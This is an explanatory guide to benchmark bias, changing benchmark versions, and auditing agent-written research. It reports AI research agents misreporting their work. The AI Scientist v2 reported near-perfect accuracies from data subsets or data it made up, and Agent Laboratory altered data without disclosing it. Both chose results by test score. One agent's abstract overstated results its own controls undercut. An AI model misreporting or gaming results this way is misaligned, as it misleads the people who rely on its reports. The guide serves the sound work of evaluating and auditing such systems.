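When the models only wrote the texts and an independent program scored the translations, the bias was −0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT-4.1 and −0.09 for Claude. When each model also scored the translations, the bias grew to −0.26, −0.29 and −0.55, and every model ranked itself first. When the models only scored translations, using texts written by people, the bias was −0.30, −0.44 and −0.30. GPT-4.1's bias was larger when it only scored (−0.44) than when it did both (−0.29), so the biases from writing and scoring don't simply add.

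The bias from writing the texts seems to arise because a model repeats a narrow set of phrases in languages it handles poorly, then translates those phrases better than other models do. About 22% of Gemini's texts contained heavy repetition. Xu and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing each model's 50 most varied texts with its 50 least varied ones. With the more varied texts, the bias shrank from −0.24 to −0.17 for Gemini and from −0.30 to −0.20 for GPT-4.1, and it disappeared for Claude. When the models also did the scoring, using the more varied texts made no significant difference for GPT-4.1.

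They also tried open-ended chat prompts and describe the bias as near zero in English and Korean. This is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's bias was −0.21 in English, about the same as its −0.22 in Bemba. With only three models, the "true" rank is also based only on the judgments of the other two, which may be biased too.

*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead used human-written benchmarks as the standard. It divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of seven models, then compared this ratio on the benchmark the model had written and on a human-written one. On average, the ratio was higher on the model's own benchmark by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A model that was average on the human-written mathematics questions would therefore score about 10% above average on its own.

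Wrong reference answers were the largest source of this advantage. Suppose a model writes 100 questions and gets ten of the reference answers wrong. If it makes eight of the same mistakes when it takes the test, it gains eight undeserved points, while a rival that answers all ten correctly loses ten. Yuan and colleagues estimated the separate effects of wrong answers, choice of topics and writing style, and attributed 67% of the total in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to wrong answers. The estimate for topics is less certain because they used another model, o3-mini, instead of human annotators.

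The most direct remedy is to have a model family that isn't being compared write the tasks and score the answers. If every major family is in the comparison, several can share the writing. In Yuan and colleagues' proposed method, the models rewrite one another's questions, and each sees the others' answers before settling on a reference answer. The final benchmark draws more tasks from the models whose results agree best with the combined results. This raised the average correlation with human-written benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833. A simpler precaution is to recalculate each model's score without the tasks its own family wrote and see whether the ranking changes.

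Changing the scorer can shift all the scores even if the ranking stays the same. When Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each scored the agents on two further benchmarks at Meta, they produced the same ranking, but Claude's scores were about 11.5 points higher. All the models in a comparison therefore need the same scorer.

Models from different families can still share a mistake, so people should check a random sample of tasks. Wrong reference answers did the most damage in Yuan and colleagues' study, so the checker should work out each answer before looking at the reference. The checker should also judge the scorer's verdicts without seeing the scorer's reasoning or the models' names. If 30 random tasks contain no faults, up to about 10% of the benchmark could still be faulty. If 100 random tasks contain no faults, the limit is about 3%.

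The tasks that every model failed, and those that only the builder's own model solved, are also worth reading because they are the most likely to have wrong answers. For the same reason, they should stay out of the estimate of the overall fault rate.

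## Compare scores when the benchmark keeps changing

When a check finds faulty tasks, the maintainers usually repair or remove them. Scores from before and after the change then come from different tests, so a chart that mixes them may show progress or a decline that never happened. Whether the old scores are still usable depends on what changed.

### Why benchmarks change

One reason benchmarks change is that their maintainers correct errors. FrontierMath, run by the research institute Epoch AI, is a set of very hard mathematics problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The changelog for version 2, released on 12 June, lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). Errors were about as common among the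 hardest problems (19 of 50) as among the rest (128 of 300).

A wrong reference answer causes correct solutions to be marked wrong, so repairs tend to raise scores. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose and rankings stayed broadly similar. In work cited by Oh, though, correcting errors in MMLU, a set of exam questions, changed the order of the models. Epoch calculated version 2 scores for a selection of notable models, so some older models may have only a version 1 score. Outsiders can't check most of the corrections, because only 12 of the 338 remaining problems are public.

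Maintainers also revise scorers. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games, depend on how many actions a player needs compared with people. The standard on each level was originally the second-best human player. In April 2026, ARC Prize switched to the median player, partly because one lucky early choice could decide how few actions were possible on a level. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that very efficient play on some levels can make up for a weak one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes both changes.

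Suppose an agent finishes a level in 40 actions, while the second-best person needed 20 and the median person 30. Switching the baseline from the second-best person to the median raises the ratio of human actions to the agent's from 0.5 to 0.75, although the agent played the same game. ARC Prize put the net effect of both changes at about half a percentage point, for people and AI alike. Chollet (2026) had reported in March that frontier systems scored below 1%, so a system that gained half a point would have raised its score by more than half without getting any better.

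A full score also became easier to get. An AI system now gets 100% by matching the median person's efficiency on every level, rather than the second-best person's. The scores that ARC Prize later reported for GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses would probably have been lower under the first rules. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) also lists new versions of several games on 14 April, the same day the scoring changed. To measure the effect of the scoring change alone, a checker would have to regrade saved runs from before that date.

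METR's correction of March 2026 changed neither the tasks nor the verdicts, only the statistics. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its results on about 230 tasks. The curve gives the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explains that its code had an extra term penalising steep curves, which made the fitted curves flatter. A strong model has most of its results on tasks shorter than its horizon, so a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the term on 3 March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell to just under 12 hours from about 14.5, which Metavert's *METR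 Benchmarking* gives as the first published figure.

Better results on easy tasks can also lower the estimate. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, which it had not, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper. METR's confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, so a 20% correction is small compared with the uncertainty. It could still reverse the ranking of two close models if one figure dates from before 3 March and the other from after.

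Leaked answers are another reason to change a benchmark. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, had leaked into public data. The paper introduces a replacement with 800 questions whose answers depend on information from 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 got 46.2% right with web tools and 9.0% without them, so it could recall few of the answers.

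A model can do better on public tasks than on private ones even if the public tasks didn't leak into its training data. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of its suite, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the model's advantage over its predecessor on the public tasks came from RE-Bench, a group of five AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that the drop only reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

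Once the best agents solve nearly every task, maintainers add harder ones. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This reduced the uncertainty for strong models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the uncertainty interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. By February, METR (2026) already called the larger suite nearly saturated in its progress report.

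Epoch AI tests models on open problems in mathematics. Mathematicians keep working on the same problems, so their solutions could end up in a model's training data. Epoch AI lists 17 problems that somebody has since solved, and it tracks each model's training cutoff. In late October 2026, the latest cutoff among the models it had tested was June, before any of the solutions.

Finally, a task can change even if nobody edits it. CORE-Bench, which tests whether published computations can be reproduced, included a paper whose dataset was at a web address that no longer works. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team dropped the task. It also points out that tasks on the open web get harder as more sites add tests to block bots.

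### Reuse, regrade or rerun

In *Continuous Benchmarks*, Terminal-Bench's maintainers sort benchmark changes by which saved results remain usable. A patch doesn't meaningfully affect scores, so old results carry over. A minor change alters the scorer but not what the agent works with, so regrading the saved outputs is enough. A major change significantly alters the agent's environment, so agents have to attempt the task again.

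Regrading saved outputs after a minor change only works if the scorer runs in a separate container from the agent. Otherwise the agent might have read or run the old tests while working, and different tests could have changed what it did. The saved outputs also have to include every file the new scorer reads.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and three agents have each attempted every task five times, giving 15 stored trials per task. The new version replaces two tasks, changes the environment of four and revises the scorer of eight. The other 86 are either patched or unchanged.

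| Tasks in the new version | Number | Stored trials that remain usable | New agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged or patched | 86 | 1,290, as they are | 0 |
| New scorer | 8 | 120, after regrading | 0 |
| New environment | 4 | 0 | 60 |
| New task | 2 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 1,410 | 90 |

The rules avoid 94% of the 1,500 runs needed to test the three agents from scratch. They also make it practical to update every agent on the leaderboard, including old ones that nobody would rerun in full.

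The benchmark's version number depends on the largest change to any single task. In a benchmark of 100 tasks, changing one task's environment therefore raises the number as much as changing 60 would. Readers can tell from the number that some results needed new runs, but not how many, so the list of changed tasks is more useful.

The maintainers decide whether a change is minor, and the words "meaningfully" and "significantly" leave much to their judgment. They have reasons to call a change minor. In this example, doing so for one environment change saves 15 runs, and Terminal-Bench's post says that benchmark builders don't like to point out flaws in their own work.

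An outsider can audit the labels in three steps. The first is to compare the old and new files of every changed task. A change to anything the agent could see or use, such as the instruction, the packages, the time limit or the memory, can affect what the agent does, and regrading can't capture that. In Anthropic's experiment with memory limits, the score rose 6 points on identical tasks, which is a good reason to treat a resource change as major.

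When a task has a new scorer, the checker runs the old and new scorers on the same stored trials and reads every trial whose verdict changed, which may be only a dozen out of 120. If most of the changes favour one agent, the new scorer may suit the way that agent works rather than fix a fault.

Checking the patches takes a sample of new runs. Suppose the checker picks ten patched tasks at random and runs one agent 15 times on the old and new versions of each. The checker runs both versions at the same time because the company that hosts the model may have changed it since the stored trials. If the tasks vary in difficulty as much as those in Miller's example, these 300 runs are enough to detect a shift of roughly 9 points in the average score on the ten tasks. If the maintainers had patched all 86 tasks and the average shift were the same, the score on the whole benchmark would move by almost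 8 points. A sample of this size can therefore reveal only large errors in the labels, and finding smaller ones takes many more runs or a close reading of the changed files.

Before release, Terminal-Bench runs the control tests on each changed task, using the reference answer and the do-nothing agent. Strong agents then attempt the task normally, and another agent, which is told to cheat, must fail. A checker can ask for the logs of these runs.

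### When the score moves and the agent does not

Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks. The maintainers then drop ten tasks that every agent solves, because those tasks no longer distinguish between agents. The agent's score falls to 50 of 90, or 55.6%, even though its work hasn't changed and none of the stored verdicts were wrong.

A newer agent, tested only on the new version, solves 52 of the 90 tasks, or 57.8%. It solved two more of the tasks that both agents attempted, but its score is lower than the older agent's published 60%. Dropping ten tasks that nobody solves would have the opposite effect, raising the older agent's score to 60 of 90, or 66.7%.

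Removing the ten easy tasks also changes the gap between two agents. If a second agent solved 50 of the original 100 tasks, including the ten easy ones, it trailed the first by 10 points. It now has 40 of 90 and trails by 11.1 points, though the difference is still ten tasks.

Researchers can compare scores from two versions of a benchmark by recalculating both on the tasks the versions share, provided those tasks and their scorers are unchanged. This requires the result for each task, which is another reason to ask for it. The comparison excludes the new tasks, so it can miss an improvement in the skill the maintainers added them to measure.

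### Designs for a moving benchmark

Some benchmarks are designed to change. They differ in what they hold constant, and this determines which scores a reader can compare.

| Design | What stays the same | What a reader can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling replacement of questions | The way of checking answers | Models tested on the same edition |
| Fixed core with monthly additions | The core questions and three control models | All models on the core, and models on different months with the controls as a yardstick |
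| Regeneration of all questions | The method of writing and filtering them | Models tested on the same edition |
| Linked environment versions | Whatever the latest change left alone | An agent before and after a known change |
| Answers recomputed from live data | The question and the code that answers it | Agents that ran on the same data |

*Skill-Based Agentic Evaluation for Real-Time Data Science Tasks* (Tamhane, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) describes LiveBench's rolling replacement as continuously refreshing the questions from real-world sources while checking answers the same way. Memorised answers then stop being useful, but two models tested a year apart may have answered few of the same questions.

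Princeton University's *SciConBench* keeps a fixed core to avoid this problem. Agents must work out the conclusion of a medical review from the research literature, with the review itself blocked. Each month the team adds a panel of newly published reviews. The team tests the latest model from each of seven laboratories, and three control models that never change, on both the core and the panels. The scores combine how many of an agent's facts are right with how many of the experts' facts it covers.

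The controls allow comparison across months. Suppose they average 0.30 on August's panel and 0.26 on September's, while an older model scored 0.33 in August and a newer one scores 0.32 in September. The newer model beats the controls by 0.06, compared with 0.03 for the older one, even though its raw score is slightly lower. This comparison assumes that September's reviews were harder for everyone by the same amount and that the controls stayed the same, which is hard to guarantee when they search a changing web. The core could also eventually leak. One sign would be a new model that beats the controls by far more on the core than on fresh panels.

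The benchmark also replaces reviews with their latest editions, and it grew from 9,110 questions at launch to 9,190 by August 2026. Before comparing two scores on the core, a checker should find out whether any of the core's reference conclusions changed in between.

Agents write all of EvoBrowseComp's questions, so the researchers can regenerate the set periodically and retire questions that have become too widely known. If an edition shares no questions with the last one, its difficulty depends entirely on the filters. One filter discards any question that all six models in a chosen group answer correctly. If the next edition's filter uses six stronger models, it will discard more of the easy questions, and an agent that hasn't changed will score lower.

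Faulty questions add more uncertainty. When people checked 400 questions, 87.8% passed all three tests of evidence, clarity and answer. Up to an eighth may therefore have some fault, and a change in that share could explain a gap of a few points between editions. Running several older agents on each new edition would show how much the difficulty had changed.

*The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProEvolve, a system developed at Amazon that derives each environment from the one before. For example, it might add payment by instalments to an online shop, along with the data and tools this requires, and leave everything else unchanged. Other changes create shortcuts between existing tools or remove tools. The system produced 200 versions of the shop with 3,000 tasks, and 20 versions of an airline booking service with 300 tasks. It scores agents on whether they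 obtained the facts each step requires, because tool names can change from one version to the next.

When versions are linked, a change in score can be traced to a known change in the environment. Such comparisons showed that agents with a memory of earlier versions often used fewer tools but completed less of the work, because their experience was out of date. The comparison isn't exact, since ProEvolve draws new tasks for each version. With an average of 15 tasks per version, the score for any single step will be noisy.

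Some questions, such as how many customers bought something last week, have answers that change over time. Tamhane and colleagues at Adobe write the reference answer as a program that fetches the current data and calculates the answer while the agent is working. If the data source changes its format, the program fails visibly instead of returning an outdated number.

A language model judged 53 test cases as pass or fail, and its verdicts were compared with those of experts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, agreement was 0.43 when the model had reference programs, 0.33 when it had references written in ordinary language, and −0.38 when it had no references. Agreement of 0.43 is modest, and 53 cases are too few to be sure that the programs work better than the written references.

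Recomputing the reference answers also makes it harder to update old scores by regrading old answers, which is otherwise the easiest method. An answer given in March has to be graded against March's data, and running the reference program in September produces a different number. Nobody can properly regrade the March answer unless the team saved the data, or at least the program's output, from the day it was given.

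### What CORE-Bench showed after agents had solved it

Researchers usually retire a saturated benchmark and build a harder one. CORE-Bench is a useful exception because they kept studying it. Its hardest level, CORE-Bench Hard, gives an agent a paper's code and data but no instructions for running them.

In December 2025, just after the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team published a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5, Nicholas Carlini ran the same model in another harness, Claude Code, and got 78%. He also found faults in the scoring. The scorer accepted numbers within a range based on three runs by people. When all three runs gave the same number, the range shrank to a single point, and the scorer rejected correct answers that differed in a late decimal place. Other questions had more than one reasonable reading. After the team fixed these problems and dropped a task whose dataset was missing,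 the score was 95%.

The score had more than doubled with no change in the model. The team explains that such faults stay hidden while agents are weak. When the benchmark was new, the best agents solved about 20% of the tasks and rarely got far enough for its scoring to matter. The team corrected the verdicts by checking Opus 4.5's answers, so comparing its 95% with an older agent's 51% is unfair until someone regrades the older agent too. An outsider could do this, because the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page offers saved runs for download.

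In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) then searched the agents' logs for other problems. They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as a result that an agent could read from an existing file without running anything. Their corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1, keeps 29 of the original tasks and adds 10.

Even with the shortcuts closed, the best agent solved all 39 tasks and several others missed only one. Results were similar on a separate set of 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, so the agents' skill doesn't seem limited to the original fields. The high scores on that set could partly come from how the researchers built it. They read the logs of failed attempts and then removed five of 24 tasks as faulty. An agent that solved 17 of the remaining 19 tasks scores 89.5%, but if it had failed all five removed tasks, it would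 have scored 70.8% on the original 24. The removals may all be justified, but reviewing failed attempts is more likely to uncover faults that lower scores than faults that raise them.

Nadgir and colleagues call accuracy saturated when the top agents' scores are statistically indistinguishable, using a formula from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026). The formula conservatively treats 39 tasks as only about six independent ones. By that rule, an agent that scores 25 out of 39 would be indistinguishable from one that scores 39, which is hard to accept. The best agents on v1.1 are so close that they are indistinguishable even when all 39 tasks are counted, but in other cases using the rule could lead researchers to call a benchmark saturated too early.

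The agents still differed in other ways. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 38 of 39 tasks, the same as GPT-5.4 at its high setting, for roughly 60% less money. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in two different harnesses, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Agents that found and fixed the cause of an error succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that replaced the original code with their own. Five agents also rated their confidence after each task. Their average confidence was 32%, although they passed 93% of the time, and no agent's ratings separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than guessing.

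The researchers also tested whether agents help people reproduce results. Five of them attempted 20 papers in 50 sessions, half with an agent and half without. Working alone took 2.11 times as long, and the true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 solo sessions reached the three-hour limit. But the researchers did not check whether the reproduced results were right, and the participants were study authors who knew when they had help.

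Scores from the old and new versions are hard to compare. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code fell from 95% on the corrected old tasks to 89.7% on v1.1. In CORE-Agent, the leaderboard team's own harness, its score rose from 42% to 82.1%. The tasks and the scorer changed in both cases, and the harness settings may have changed too, so the totals alone don't show why one score fell while the other nearly doubled.

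### What to state with a score

A score from a benchmark that keeps changing is only useful if readers can find out which test produced it. They first need the benchmark's version and number of tasks, since the same results can give a score of 60% or 55.6% depending on how many tasks are counted. If the tasks have their own versions, as the games in ARC-AGI-3 do, a link to the full list of versions is even better.

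A reported score should include the dates of the runs and of any later recalculation. METR updates its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in place, so a citation without a date may lead to a different number a few months later. The scorer and any statistical method applied to its verdicts also need their own versions. Without them, readers could not detect METR's correction, which changed no tasks or verdicts.

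The harness needs a version number as well as a name. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard for code quality, shows the model, harness, effort level and version in each row. In its top two rows, GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex 0.145.0 and GPT-6 Astra in Codex 0.153.3, so we can't attribute a difference in their scores to the models alone.

A complete entry for the invented agent above could read, "The agent scored 55.6% (50 of 90 tasks, 15 trials each) on benchmark 5.0, using scorer 5.0 and harness 2.3 at high effort. The runs are from March 2026, and the score was recalculated in September 2026. The agent scored 60% on benchmark 4.2, which is still available."

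The last part is easy to leave out, but it determines whether anyone can repair a broken comparison later. If the old version still runs, a checker can test a new model on it and compare the score directly with the older ones. Epoch still links to version 1 of FrontierMath, but most of the problems are private, so outsiders would depend on Epoch to run it. No new model can attempt the CORE-Bench task whose dataset is missing, though saved outputs from such a task may still allow a regrade.

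## Check whether the results support the conclusions

A rerun can reproduce every number in a paper even when the results don't support its main conclusion. This happened in the last of the five studies in which Fujimura let an agent choose its own question. The agent asked whether satellite embeddings, which summarise a year of images of a place as a list of numbers, help to match wetlands with similar water regimes. It already had data on terrain, surface water and drainage, and the abstract of its first draft reported that the embeddings improved on these data. When the reviewing model reran the study, it got a byte-identical copy of the paper and its list of claims.

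The agent had also run null controls to measure how much the result changed for reasons unrelated to the embeddings. Some runs shuffled the embeddings so they no longer matched their wetlands, and others used different random seeds. The controls changed the result as much as the real embeddings did. Before seeing any results, the agent had written a rule for qualifying its claim, but it didn't apply the rule in the abstract. After the review, it restated its main result as "an increment attributable to the embeddings was not established".

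The reviewer reproduced the numbers in the other four drafts too, and its main objections were again about what they meant.

| What the agent studied | The reviewer's leading finding |
|---|---|
| Detecting one-year changes in tree cover from embeddings | The correction under test had little to correct, so its lack of effect was largely predictable |
| Estimating from published forecasts how likely several places are to exceed a temperature together | Much of the result followed from the mathematics of a 50-member forecast |
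| Choosing where to sample again to measure change in Swiss crops | One database supplied both the true answers and the labels used to audit them |
| Placing training points to find small wetlands on a map | The abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions with different results |
| Matching wetlands with embeddings | The null controls moved the result as much as the real embeddings |

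The reviewer raised 40 findings across the five drafts: one critical (about the null controls), 25 moderate and 14 minor. The agent adopted 29 in full and 11 in part. Since it rejected none, it may have accepted some that were wrong. Nobody checked the final versions against the records, so we don't know whether the revisions fixed the problems or added new ones. Two other models reviewed the final papers without the code or data. In 19 of their 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design, a weakness that rerunning the study can't detect.

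### The order of an audit

An audit of the conclusions has five steps:

1. Match each claim to the run that produced it.
2. Check the baselines and look for data leakage.
3. Compare the plan with what the authors reported.
4. Search the trace for discarded attempts.
5. Run the experiment most likely to refute the claim.

The first four steps mostly involve reading, provided the checker has already collected the records. The last requires new runs, and it comes last because the earlier steps show where the claim is weakest.

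### Match each claim to a run

The checker finds the run behind each claim in the abstract and reads the code that ran. *CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can uncover. The system it describes, built largely at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), takes ideas from research papers, then writes, runs and reports experiments on AI agents in virtual environments. A person picked 50 of its roughly 2,000 ideas, and the system attempted each five times, at an average of $4.23 per attempt. It flagged 19 results as possible discoveries.

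Three outside researchers read the 19 papers without the code. At least two of the three found 13 of the results sound and new enough to pass. One of the system's developers then read the code and logs and repeated the experiments with more samples. Seven of the 13 results failed this second check.

Three of the seven failed because the effect disappeared in the larger sample. The other four had faults in the method or the comparison. In the worst case, the system reported that an agent did better if it built a graph of its surroundings and verified the graph before using it. But in the code, both this agent and the one it was compared with picked their actions at random and never used the graph.

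Jansen and colleagues warn that such faults are hard to find because the program usually does part of what the paper describes. The fault may be a single line, and the code for their experiments averaged 506 lines. One shortcut is to start from the number in the abstract and work backwards to see whether the new component affects it. Another is to disable the component, such as the agent's graph, and run the code again. If the score stays the same, the component can't explain it.

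Six of the 19 claims survived, but the share could be much higher or lower for other systems. A person had already filtered the ideas, and the final judge had helped to build the system. Jansen and colleagues call the six "candidate discoveries".

### Baselines and data leakage

Of the 13 claims that failed either review of CodeScientist's results, six relied on baselines or models that were too simple. Several were based on comparing a specially built agent with one that acts at random, which almost any agent should beat. The useful comparison is with an equally tuned version of the same agent that lacks the new part.

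Even a very simple baseline can be informative if it beats the method being tested. In Fujimura's crop study, returning to the same locations each year gave much smaller errors than sampling new ones. But assuming that nothing had changed gave even smaller errors at every sampling budget. A reader who saw only the first comparison would conclude that the method was worth using.

Data leakage happens when information from the test data influences the method under test. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for it in two systems that carry out whole studies, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task that neither system could have memorised, in which a model has to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes. Then they flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels without telling the systems. A model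 that had learned the rule perfectly would score 80% or 70% respectively, so any score well above those figures needs explaining.

Neither The AI Scientist v2 nor Agent Laboratory used the test labels for training. But in four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies of 97% to 100% after running the experiments on small samples of the data or on data it had made up, and the papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory also changed the data in two of its 20 runs and did not disclose this in either case.

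A checker can flip labels too. If a model is right on a share *a* of a yes-or-no test and the checker flips a random share *f* of the labels, its new score should be about

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

A model that scored 95% should fall to about 77% when a fifth of the labels are flipped. If it still scores 95%, either it had access to the flipped labels or the score comes from different data.

The choice of data can also favour a method without any leakage. Luo and colleagues gave The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory a choice of 20 datasets with meaningless names, at five levels of difficulty. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest level, compared with 18% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy data, but in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on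 the list. A checker should therefore ask why the authors chose their datasets and try the method on one they didn't choose.

### The plan and the discarded attempts

To compare the plan with the paper, the checker lists every condition, measure and control in the plan and marks each as reported, changed or missing. This can reveal omissions like those in Fujimura's fourth study. The plan has to be dated before the results, as the plans in Fujimura's study were.

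Departing from a plan is sometimes reasonable, but readers need to know about it. Fujimura registered five runs in advance, not counting a pilot. After seeing three results, Fujimura decided to count the pilot and drop the fifth run. The paper reports this as a deviation, so readers can judge whether it matters.

A report can omit a measure for reasons other than hiding a bad result. Luo and colleagues gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy. When a particular one came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs, including ten where the other would have made the results look better. The order of the list seems to have caused the omission, but readers still miss half the evidence.

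Both systems let test scores influence which result they reported. In a sound study, researchers choose between versions using separate validation data and use the test data once, at the end. Luo and colleagues gave each system sets of five candidate results, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the order of the test scores only. A system that chose by validation score would have kept its choice.

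| Candidate the system selected | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2: best on validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2: worst on validation | 0% | 49.0% |
| Agent Laboratory: best on validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst on validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |

Selecting by test score inflates the published figure in the same way as reporting the best of many attempts. CodeScientist had a similar weakness, because it could flag an idea if only one of its five attempts looked interesting. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive in five attempts is 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). This could help explain why three effects vanished in larger samples.

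The checker should list every run in the trace that produced a score and see whether applying the authors' selection rule gives the published score. The checker should also look closely at any changes made just after a disappointing score, especially changes to the data, the measure or the pass threshold, and at any test score that the agent saw before its final run.

Luo and colleagues also measured how much the records help. For each of four faults, they collected 200 projects, half of which had the fault, and asked a Gemini model to identify the faulty ones. The model was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the traces and code. The share of faulty projects it caught rose from 47% to 78%, but it still wrongly flagged 30% of the projects without the fault. The gain was largest for data leakage, where accuracy rose from 46%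 to 80%.

These figures may not apply to faults that arise naturally. The two systems produced little or no leakage or misuse of measures, so the researchers inserted such faults by hand and edited the traces to match. The comparison also adds traces and code at the same time, so the figures don't show which helped more.

### Run the experiment most likely to refute the claim

Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that agents make it too easy to find support for a claim. An agent analysing data can keep changing the analysis until something looks publishable, whereas each version of the software it writes has to pass tests that can fail. Fa and Culjak therefore want every claim to come with the best attempt to disprove it. Researchers used to skip such attempts because they took time, but an agent can run them in very little time.

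In one demonstration, two agents analyzed the same US health survey. One had to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other had to find no link. Both had to use defensible methods, and both succeeded. The first agent found that each additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (95% interval 0.023 to 0.068 lower). The second reported no association.

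The two agents' conclusions differ more than their estimates do. The second agent estimated a score 0.005 points higher per 10 nmol/L, with an interval from 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher. That interval includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the effect. The effect is also tiny on a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27. The example shows that an agent can reach the conclusion it was told to reach, but a checker who compares the intervals as well as the conclusions can see how little the two analyses disagree.

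A good refuting experiment usually removes the supposed cause and leaves everything else unchanged. Fujimura's agent did this by shuffling the embeddings. In the invented contract study, where the agent truncated the contracts only for method B, the checker would give both methods the same text and see whether A still performs better.

But an agent can choose refutation tests that its claim is sure to survive. For example, it could rerun the contract study on 500 new questions, and A would win again because the code still shortens B's contracts. Suppose a claim passes a test 95% of the time if it is true and 90% of the time if it is false. Someone who thought the claim had a 50% chance of being true should raise that to only 51% after it passes. If a false claim would pass 10% of the time, they should raise it to 90%.

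Three precautions make weak refutations less likely. Someone other than the producer should choose the experiment, and Fa and Culjak suggest that reviewers use their own agents to attack the main claim. The checker should also write down beforehand which result would refute the claim, since Fujimura's agent chose a good control and then disregarded it. The checker can also try the experiment on a claim known to be false. In the contract study, the checker could run one method under two names and shorten the contracts for one of them. If the experiment doesn't refute the claim that one is better, it is too weak.

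Statistics can't replace these precautions. Fa and Culjak discuss POPPER, a 2025 system in which agents design a series of tests for a hypothesis. It converts each test's p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no effect, and combines the e-values from successive tests. If it multiplies them and accepts a hypothesis only when the product reaches 20, chance alone will cause a false acceptance at most 5% of the time. That limit doesn't guarantee that the tests are relevant to the hypothesis. In one of POPPER's false positives, an agent found a genetic association in a type of white blood cell and wrongly took it as evidence that the gene had the hypothesized regulatory role.

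Fa and Culjak also hold that in the empirical sciences, reanalysing existing data is never enough, and an agent's findings remain hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. This requirement is hard to meet in medicine, where the experiment may be a clinical trial, but much easier in computational research, where the checker can usually change the code and run it again.

### Match the check to the kind of result

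Some results allow much stronger checks than others. Ding and colleagues rank checks in eight tiers, by whether passing means the claim is true and how hard it is for an agent to pass without being right. The table places five common kinds of result on their scale.

| Result | Check | Tier | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Proof-checking program | 1 | Whether the formal statement matches the claim |
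| Constructed object, such as a circuit | Program that tests the object | 2 | Whether the object is new, and whether the program tests the right property |
| Computed experiment | Run on held-out data | 2 | Why the result occurred, and whether it holds elsewhere |
| Laboratory measurement | Instrument or assay | 3 | The explanation, and anything the instrument can't detect |
| Interpretation | Expert opinion | 6 | Whether the experts are right |

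The other tiers are cited sources (4), learned scoring models and other stand-ins for the real goal (5), agreement among agents (7) and a model's own opinion (8). The order is debatable in places. Ding and colleagues put cited sources above experts because an agent can mislead a person, but judging whether a source supports a conclusion often takes an expert.

A high-tier check may also cover only part of a claim. All five of Fujimura's drafts passed a rerun, but most of their problems took judgement to find. The ranking is therefore most useful when applied to each claim separately. Suppose a laboratory robot makes a compound, an instrument confirms the yield, and a language model explains why the reaction worked. The yield has a tier 3 check, but the explanation is untested. Ding and colleagues warn that the best-checked part of a result often makes the untested part seem more credible.

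### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

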